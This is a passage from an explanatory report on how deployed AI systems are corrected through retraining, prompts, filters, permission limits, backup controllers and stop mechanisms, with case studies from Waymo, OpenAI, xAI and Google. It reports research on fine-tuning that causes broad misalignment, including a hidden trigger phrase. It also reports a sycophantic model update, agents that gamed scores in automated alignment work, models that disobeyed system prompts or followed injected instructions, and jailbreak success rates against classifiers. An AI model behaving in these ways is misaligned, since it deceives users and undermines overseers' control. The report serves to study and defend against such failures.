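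Collecting examples often takes the longest. The lender learns whether a loan was good only after months or years of payments, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the network has rejected nearly all returning parents, the lender has few records of how they repay. It can approve some of them on trial and wait to see whether they repay, or it can ask experienced loan officers to decide a batch of past applications and train the network on their decisions, including their mistakes.

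The developer can then train a new network from scratch on the old and new examples together, or fine-tune the existing one. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but if the new examples are all about parental leave, the network may start getting other questions wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and developers usually guard against it by mixing old examples in with the new. An operator with access to the weights can do the retraining itself, though in the EU a substantial change to a high-risk system can make the operator its legal "provider".

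A careful developer moves users to the new version gradually. It may first run the new network alongside the old one, without using the new network's answers, and compare the two. It may then give the new network one case in a hundred, and then more. If something goes wrong, the developer restores the old weights, which also brings back the original error. Restoring them doesn't reverse the decisions the new version has already made, so someone still has to find the applicants it wrongly refused.

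### A higher score with 200 new errors

Suppose the developer tests both versions on the same 10,000 past cases. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, so errors fall from 500 to 400. Comparing the two versions case by case also shows which errors retraining fixed and any new ones it introduced.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
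| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 300 errors but gets 200 cases wrong that the old version got right. These regressions make up half of its remaining errors. The net gain is still too large to attribute to chance. If the two versions were equally good, about 250 of the 500 changed cases would be corrections, and the number would seldom exceed 275.

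Many regressions come from the overlapping gradients described above, but some are unrelated to the new examples. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights still disagree on some cases.

Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy for a small group falls sharply. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and that the old version got five of them wrong. If 20 of the 200 regressions fall in this group and none of the corrections do, accuracy for the group drops from 95 to 75 per cent while the overall figure goes up.

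New errors can also do more harm than old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people decided when to rely on an AI adviser. A more accurate update could make the person and the adviser perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where people had learned to rely on the old one.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, which is 9,300 out of 9,500 here, or 97.9 per cent. They also propose adding a penalty for regressions to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

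L + λD

L is the ordinary error over all the examples, and D counts the error again for those that the old version got right. A larger λ penalizes new mistakes on those examples more heavily, but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. As a simpler precaution, the developer can keep a list of cases that every new version must get right, and add each error it corrects to the list. Both methods protect only the cases in the training data or on the list.

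### Narrow training with broad effects

In language models, the side effects can extend to subjects with no visible connection to the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model eight open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20 per cent of its answers, the model gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans, which the original GPT-4o never did.

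The effect did not appear in a comparison model trained on similar insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, so the insecure code cannot have been the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the affected model picked up something about the kind of assistant that would slip such code to an unsuspecting user. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model misbehaved broadly when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

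*Nature* published a later version in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the share of such answers rose to about half. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

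These researchers used harmful examples on purpose and asked questions likely to bring out the effect, so a bank or hospital cannot use the percentages to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. But a company could train on bad examples by accident, for instance by using old customer-service records that contain careless advice. The damage may be easy to undo once somebody notices it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behaviour. They also identified an internal feature, active on text about morally dubious characters, that predicted the misbehaviour and could serve as a warning sign.

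An ordinary product update caused a milder problem for far more people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and rash decisions. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

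The release had scored well on its tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The problem became clear after two days of general use. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

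The rollback was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A business that built a service on the model could have reported the flattery but could not have restored the old weights itself. The case also shows how a staged release can fail. The trial group rated the new version well partly because people like flattery, so a larger trial using the same measure might have had the same result.

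### Ten failures with known tests

Where good tests exist, retraining can work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including flattery, deception, invented facts, social bias and leaks of private information. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

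Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. A monitoring model checked that the code did not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, for roughly 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

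The score on each test measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new version closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so an agent could not make up for failure on one test with a high score on another. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

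On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model in multi-turn conversations.

The improvements were often partial. In two full runs on flattery, the best methods closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from each attempt and because the agents' figure is the best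 of about 150 noisy scores.

To catch side effects, Chen and colleagues tested each new version on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a version if its 95 per cent error range on any test lay entirely below the original model's. This rules out a large loss of these abilities, but a small loss could pass. So could a set of regressions like the 200 above, if an equal number of corrections cancelled them out in the average. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

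The agents sometimes cheated. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about errors that neither people nor monitors catch, which would leave developers confident in a model that still misbehaves. Their argument concerns work that is hard to check, and Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly to avoid that difficulty.

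A final experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and had to reduce all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. Training may soon be one of the quicker steps in the cycle for failures that people can already describe and measure. OpenAI would have had to add a test for flattery before it could use this process against it in April 2025.

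### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo develops its robotaxi software and owns and runs the fleet, so it can find an error, change the software and update every car without asking a customer or supplier. Even so, it has had trouble correcting one error, in which its cars drive past school buses that have stopped to let children on or off.

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

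Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The software has features that keep a car from blocking what Waymo classes as priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

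Waymo described a regression. The existing features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until a change to another part of the software triggered it.

The first event that Waymo knows of took place on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. After final testing, Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event and 18 days after the committee's decision. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software before Waymo filed the report. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic tickets, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions.

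The new software is supposed to stop a car from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Neither Waymo's report nor NHTSA's published documents show whether the engineers changed learned weights, written rules or both. Systems that predict what other road users will do often rely on neural networks, but an order of priority could be a line of ordinary code. The case therefore shows how hard it can be to correct a deployed driving system, but not how well retraining works.

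Violations continued after the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied that five more violations had occurred since then. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, because installation only began on 5 November, but that does not explain the later violations. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (FOX 7 Austin) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's count for the school year to 24. At least one of these had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a remote worker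 wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals.

In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two cars. Waymo said the session was for collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Such a session can supply useful training examples, but it is a weak test of a rare error. If a car fails once in 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a test with 300 encounters would miss the fault about three times in four. Waymo's chief safety officer said the fleet encountered school buses thousands of times a week (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), so the same fault would produce several violations every week.

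The school district's police compared Waymo with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and about 98 per cent of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, which is unfair to Waymo in one respect because the fleet drives far more than any person does. But the cars all run the same software, so a ticket for one of them doesn't change how any of them drive until the company updates them all.

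The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running while it worked on the problem. Waymo refused, according to the district, CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company refused because it considered the recent updates sufficient. In a separate 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles, Waymo did make operational changes as an interim remedy, NHTSA's records show.

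NHTSA had to ask Waymo what the update had changed. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had made a suitable correction and would file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 3 December NHTSA sent a much longer list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It asked for a dated description of every relevant change since March 2020, including whether Waymo had withdrawn the earlier version and whether the changed part could be swapped with earlier ones. It also asked Waymo to explain the system's decision in each incident, with additional views of the system's perception and planning where video did not make its behaviour clear.

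On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The public summary gives no total. Bot Mutiny, an unsigned news site, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the agency marked the figure as confidential in its filing.

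The update may have lowered the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and the period afterwards was much longer, so a lower rate could still add up to a larger number. Without monthly counts and the number of school buses the cars met, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out the rate. But the update did not end the problem, and Waymo's belief in December that it had done enough was at least premature.

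The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. If so, later changes may have fixed what the November update did not. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate, and it could press Waymo for a further recall.

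### Approving a medical update in advance

Waymo could install its correction without waiting for a regulator to approve it. Makers of medical AI systems in the United States often cannot, because a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, excluding the time a company takes to answer its questions. During the review, a hospital may have to use a version with a known error even though the maker has a better one ready.

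In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the company describes which changes it intends to make and how it will check them. It does not have to apply again for changes it makes according to the plan.

Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a company's plan for changing its software should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and deliver it to users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

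A model that looks for bleeding in brain scans might miss too many cases on a new brand of scanner. A plan could allow the company to retrain it with images from new scanners. The protocol might require images from several hospitals, a test set that nobody used in training, and a detection rate no lower than before on each of the older scanners. The last condition is a regression test, which the company has to write down before it knows the result. If the new version fails, the company may not release it under the plan.

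Such a plan shortens only one part of the delay. The company still has to hear about the missed bleeds, collect scans with reliable diagnoses, and retrain and test the system. Hospitals may then take weeks to install the update. The plan also adds work to the original application, since the FDA has to review it together with the device.

The FDA also expects the plan to describe specific modifications that the agency can assess beforehand and that keep the device within its intended use, so a company cannot ask for general permission to fix whatever goes wrong. If the plan covered only new scanners and the model turned out to miss bleeds in patients with a certain kind of implant, the company would probably need a new application. The hospital cannot use the plan to retrain the model itself, but it can send these patients' scans straight to a radiologist until the company delivers a new version.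 Doing so doesn't require changing the model's weights.

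## What can rules and filters around the model prevent?

A hospital that sends certain scans straight to a radiologist has put a constraint layer around its model. The table lists six kinds of layer, roughly from weakest to strongest, with approximate times.

| Layer | What it checks | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing; the model receives them as text and may or may not follow them | The operator, within the developer's own rules | Minutes |
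| Decision threshold | Whether a score is above a set number | Whoever turns scores into decisions, usually the operator | Minutes, plus time for testing |
| Input and output filters | Text, images or values on their way into or out of the model | Whoever runs the filter | Minutes to block a word or label; days or weeks to retrain a filter |
| Tool and permission limits | Each action the system attempts | Whoever administers the accounts and tools | Minutes |
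| Operating limits | Place, time, weather or type of case | The operator, and in some industries a regulator | Hours to narrow them; often months to widen them |
| Backup controller | Whether the system is about to leave the range in which the backup can still keep it safe | The manufacturer | Months, because engineers must verify it again |

Written instructions limit the model only if it follows them. Separate software or people enforce the other limits, whatever the model outputs.

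### Instructions to the model

A chatbot's network processes the operator's system prompt and the user's message with the same weights. Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but no code enforces that priority.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how often models give the system prompt priority over a user's conflicting request. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. They gave 32 model configurations 499 tasks containing such a conflict and ran each task five times. On average the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent when the request did not conflict with it. On the conflicting tasks, GPT 5.4 scored 98.3 per cent and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4 per cent.

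The results also depended on what the prompt required.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Keep to permitted topics and viewpoints | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets or with permitted settings | 91.5% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Use no tools except the ones named | 70.4% |
| Do not leave specified details out of a record | 68.7% |
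| Use no tools at all | 53.2% |

A ban on all tools is the simplest of these instructions to write, but the models broke it almost half the time. An operator can reliably prevent tool use by not connecting any tools.

Better wording helps somewhat. On 99 requests that McCauley and colleagues tested at several levels of strictness, compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. It fell to 85.0 per cent when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal. To pass, a model then had to both keep the rule and give the right refusal, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often. Simply encouraging models to follow instructions better seems to do little. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), a system prompt that did this did not improve their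 performance.

Software agents also read emails, web pages and files, which may contain instructions. The models in the HiddenLayer tests disregarded such instructions 69.6 per cent of the time on average. They were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at keeping their answers in the right language or format. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test of this kind, so not all current models have this weakness.

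Operators tend to add a rule to the prompt after each complaint, but the longer the list, the less likely a model is to follow all of it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, such as a required closing sentence and a list of forbidden words. With 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed all of them. Even a model that follows each rule 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 in only 45 per cent of its answers (0.99⁸⁰). At 95 per cent per rule, the figure falls below 2 per cent.

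Rules with exceptions inside exceptions are even harder for models to follow. A shop might allow refunds within 30 days, except on sale items, unless the item is faulty. In *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 fully complied with rules nested three deep in 35.3 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 22.7 per cent, and the other models in at most 6 per cent.

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers that make claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. They found support for the view that operators can use these instructions to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it, but also many findings that models did not follow them. They warn that governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to treat these instructions as something to inspect and regulate, which may give a false sense of control. The developer also adds rules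 above the operator's prompt and users add preferences below it, and these parties often cannot see one another's text.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, several changes to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, had effects well beyond their subject. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects.

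The person who made the change got past xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised a stricter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and began publishing its prompts. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that it had not made clear whether the May change explained answers in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll.

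Publishing the prompts did not prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. In its apology, xAI attributed the messages to newly active instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Neither instruction mentions Jews, so a reviewer would have had to guess at this effect or test for it.

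A prompt accompanies every message, so a sentence meant for one subject can affect the answers on all the others. An operator can withdraw a bad instruction within minutes, but this speed also adds risk, because the operator can introduce one just as quickly, without the tests that usually precede the release of new model weights.

### Thresholds and the rarity of harm

A filter for harmful outputs usually gives each output a score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are harmful. If the filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest, it stops 950 harmful outputs, misses 50, and blocks 4,995 harmless ones. Only 16 per cent of the 5,945 blocked outputs are harmful, because harmless outputs are so much more common that even a small error rate among them leads to more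 blocks than the harmful outputs do.

The operator can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. The middle row below is the example. The other rows are calculated by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Harmful share of blocked outputs |
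|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 824 | 176 | 500 | 62% |
| As in the example | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Lower | 990 | 10 | 29,000 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row's value to the bottom row's catches 40 more harmful outputs but blocks about 24,000 more harmless ones, or about 600 for each additional harmful output caught. An operator might accept that to block weapon instructions, but probably not to block an occasional rude remark.

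The share of correct blocks also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If 1 per cent of the outputs in the example were harmful instead of 0.1 per cent, about 66 per cent of the outputs the same filter blocked would be harmful. Operators therefore cannot assume that a filter will do as well on their own traffic as it did on a test set in which half the examples were harmful.

Google used a confidence threshold to deal with an error in its image recognition software. In 2020 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch found that the software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" under a light-coloured overlay. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that Google apologised and now shows the "gun" label only when the software is highly certain. This should reduce false alarms,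 but the software will also miss some real guns. If it still scores the two hands differently, the threshold only hides that bias when the scores fall below it.

### What filters can catch, and at what cost

The simplest filters are ordinary code. A hospital can reject any suggested dose above a fixed maximum, and a bank can withhold any answer that contains an account number. Such rules work exactly as written, but they cannot recognise a dangerous request in free text, because people can phrase it in many ways. Developers train a classifier, usually a smaller neural network, to detect those requests.

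*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with published weights that operators can run themselves. The classifier returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the highest-scoring policy category, and the operator decides whether to allow the text, block it or send it to a person. Its developers sort their training examples into much finer categories so that they can trace a failure to a gap in the data and fill it. They need these categories because a classifier's weights are as hard to correct by hand as those of the model it guards. However, the operator can replace or retrain the filter without changing the main model.

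Some of the most detailed performance figures come from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions. In tests with requests designed to get past Claude's training, 86 per cent succeeded without a filter and 4.4 per cent with the first version, which raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The newer version refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests and adds about 1 per cent to computing costs.

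Most of the savings in compute come from checking in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first tried a small classifier that screened all the traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to a larger one. The small classifier needed a third as much compute as the large one, so the pair needed 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 per cent, of the compute the large one would have needed to screen everything. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not lead to a refusal, so the developers could set that stage's threshold low.

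The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Like the loan scorecard, it adds up weighted inputs, in this case numbers that Claude's network has already calculated while writing an answer:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers, W the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the developers average the totals over several neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already done most of it, but only a party with access to the model's internal states can run it. An operator that uses a model through an API has to rely on the developer for this kind of filter or run a separate classifier on the text.

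Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several test systems so that they refused 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measured how well the filter held up against people trying to defeat it. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final version. This is strong evidence for a filter, but it comes from the company that built it and concerns a narrow subject on which the developers could write detailed rules. The tests also do not measure the share of harmful outputs caught in normal use, which would require knowing about the ones that nobody noticed. Outside experts defeated an earlier two-stage version, though with considerable effort.

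### The label that Google Photos removed

An output filter is most reliable when the model can produce only a fixed set of outputs. In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the software from applying that label to anything and promised to fix the problem.

Eight years later, reporters searched a collection of 44 images for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos, but the only primates it found were lemurs. It found none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the company had blocked these labels because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

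The block prevented more insulting uses of the label and took far less time than retraining. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who later worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label at least for a while. But the block also removed every correct use of the label and did not fix the cause. Two former employees said Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people. Google says it has since improved its technology and made its image collections more diverse, but users cannot check whether that solved the problem while the label stays blocked.

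Google has since introduced a Gemini-based search in Photos. In March 2026 it agreed to add a simple switch back to the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). No one appears to have published a test since 2023 of whether either search finds gorillas, so it is unclear whether the block remains.

### Limits on tools and permissions

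A software agent acts by sending requests to other programs, for example to read a file, send an email or pay a refund. The program that receives a request can check it against a list of permissions and refuse it if it is not allowed. The model takes no part in this check, so the result does not depend on how well it follows instructions. For example, an agent without a password for the payment system cannot make payments.

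Permissions can be precise. A shop might let its agent read orders but not change them, let it pay refunds of up to £50 each and £500 a day in total, and require it to ask an employee about anything larger. An administrator can usually change these figures in minutes. Whoever controls the accounts can set these permissions, so an operator can often restrict an agent even if another company owns the model.

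The limits restrict what the agent does, regardless of its reasons. The shop's agent can still pay £40 to a customer who is not entitled to it, because the payment breaks no rule, though the cap on the daily total limits the loss. Broad permissions weaken the other limits, since an agent that may run any command on a computer can do nearly everything its account can do. But an agent with very few permissions may not be able to do the job it was bought for.

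### Limits on where and when a system runs

Operators can also keep a system away from the conditions in which it fails. For self-driving vehicles, the operational design domain sets out the roads, weather and times of day in which a vehicle may drive itself. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, detected the water, slowed down and drove into it.

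That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company says this interim remedy narrowed the approved scope of operation to exclude more of the conditions in which a car is likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo made the change on all 3,791 vehicles through weather-related operational controls and new maps. The interim remedy did not change how the cars respond to water once they reach it. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

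Nine days later, a storm in Atlanta exposed the weak point of the interim measure. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo uses these alerts to plan for floods, so it lacked the information it needed to keep the car off the road. It suspended service in Atlanta and said it was still working on software updates. The Next Web reported a pause in five cities. Waymo did not answer when AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, asked how its cars would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

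A limit is more dependable if the operator can tell in advance where it applies. A car does not have to recognise a construction zone to stay off a freeway, because the map shows where the freeways are. On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, started installing corrected software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in April, after six similar events in Phoenix, but relaxed the restriction before the May events, once it had improved how the cars learned about and responded to closures.

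Waymo could impose all these limits within about a day because it owns and runs the fleet. Regulators can impose them too, as the California Department of Motor Vehicles did when it barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Relaxing the limits takes longer. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* says that after the same department approved a larger operating domain in November 2025, the company had to ask a second state agency to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

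Other operators can also limit which cases a model handles. A hospital can restrict a model to adults if the developer trained it on adults, and a lender can send all applications from the self-employed to its staff. Somebody still has to deal with the excluded cases, so the limit's usefulness depends on how well they do it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Some machines have a second controller that takes over when the main one is about to cause danger. Lui Sha and others developed this approach, called the Simplex design, in the 1990s for control systems with parts too complex to verify. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can prove safe under stated conditions, and a monitor that switches between them.

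The monitor does not need to know how the complex controller makes its decisions. It only has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a neural network drives a car at speed v, and the backup does nothing except brake. To stop in time it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how strongly they slow the car. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 33, or about 43 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another two metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over when an obstacle is a little more than 45 metres away. It does so whatever the network intended to do.

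The guarantee holds only under the conditions the engineers assumed. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs about 77 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry roads would act too late. The guarantee also depends on the monitor receiving correct information about the obstacle. If that information comes from a neural network that recognises objects in camera images, the proof covers the braking but not the recognition. A monitor that acts too early also causes problems, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so engineers must again choose a threshold that balances the two risks.

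The Next Web wrote that the Waymo car in San Antonio kept driving because its decision system had no rule requiring it to stop for water in its path. Waymo's filing gives no cause but confirms that the car detected the water and did not stop, so a monitor could have acted on that detection. The monitor would also have needed an estimate of the water's depth to avoid stopping the car at every puddle.

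The design also requires a safe action simple enough to verify. For a car, this is often braking, and for some medical pumps it may be a fixed low dose. A chatbot can fall back on a standard reply, and a lender using a credit model can fall back on a scorecard or a loan officer. The system then keeps working in a reduced form instead of shutting down completely. But no simple program can determine whether a free-text answer about tax law is correct, so a monitor for such answers would face the same difficulty as the model.

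### Errors that a rule can describe

A layer can prevent an error if somebody can describe the error in terms of inputs, outputs or actions that the layer can observe. The lender whose network refuses people returning from parental leave could write a rule that sends every such refusal to a loan officer, and start using it the same day, long before it had enough examples to retrain the network. The hospitals in the pneumonia project could have admitted every patient with asthma, whatever risk the model predicted.

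The lender could not write a general rule against refusing creditworthy applicants, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one. A rule that could tell them apart would be a better credit model than the one it was supposed to correct. A filter has similar trouble catching a chatbot's false statements. It can check whether a cited court case exists in a register, but checking the chatbot's summary against the judgment would take another model, which would make errors of its own.

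An error that is easy to describe may be hard to detect. The rule that a car must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights is simple, but software that enforces it has to recognise the bus and its lights.

People also have to know about an error before they can write a rule against it, so a rule about asthma would not have protected the pneumonia patients from any other errors the neural networks had learned.

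## What does a stop mechanism stop, and who may use it?

An operator can use a stop mechanism, or kill switch, even if nobody understands the network's weights. When no rule covers an error, the operator can halt the system first and look for the cause later. But halting leaves the weights unchanged, so the system may repeat the error after a restart. The switch also stops only the part of the system it controls.

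### Four levels of stopping

| What halts | What keeps running | Who can usually halt it |
|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a payment | The rest of the task and all other sessions | An overseer, or a rule that holds the action for approval |
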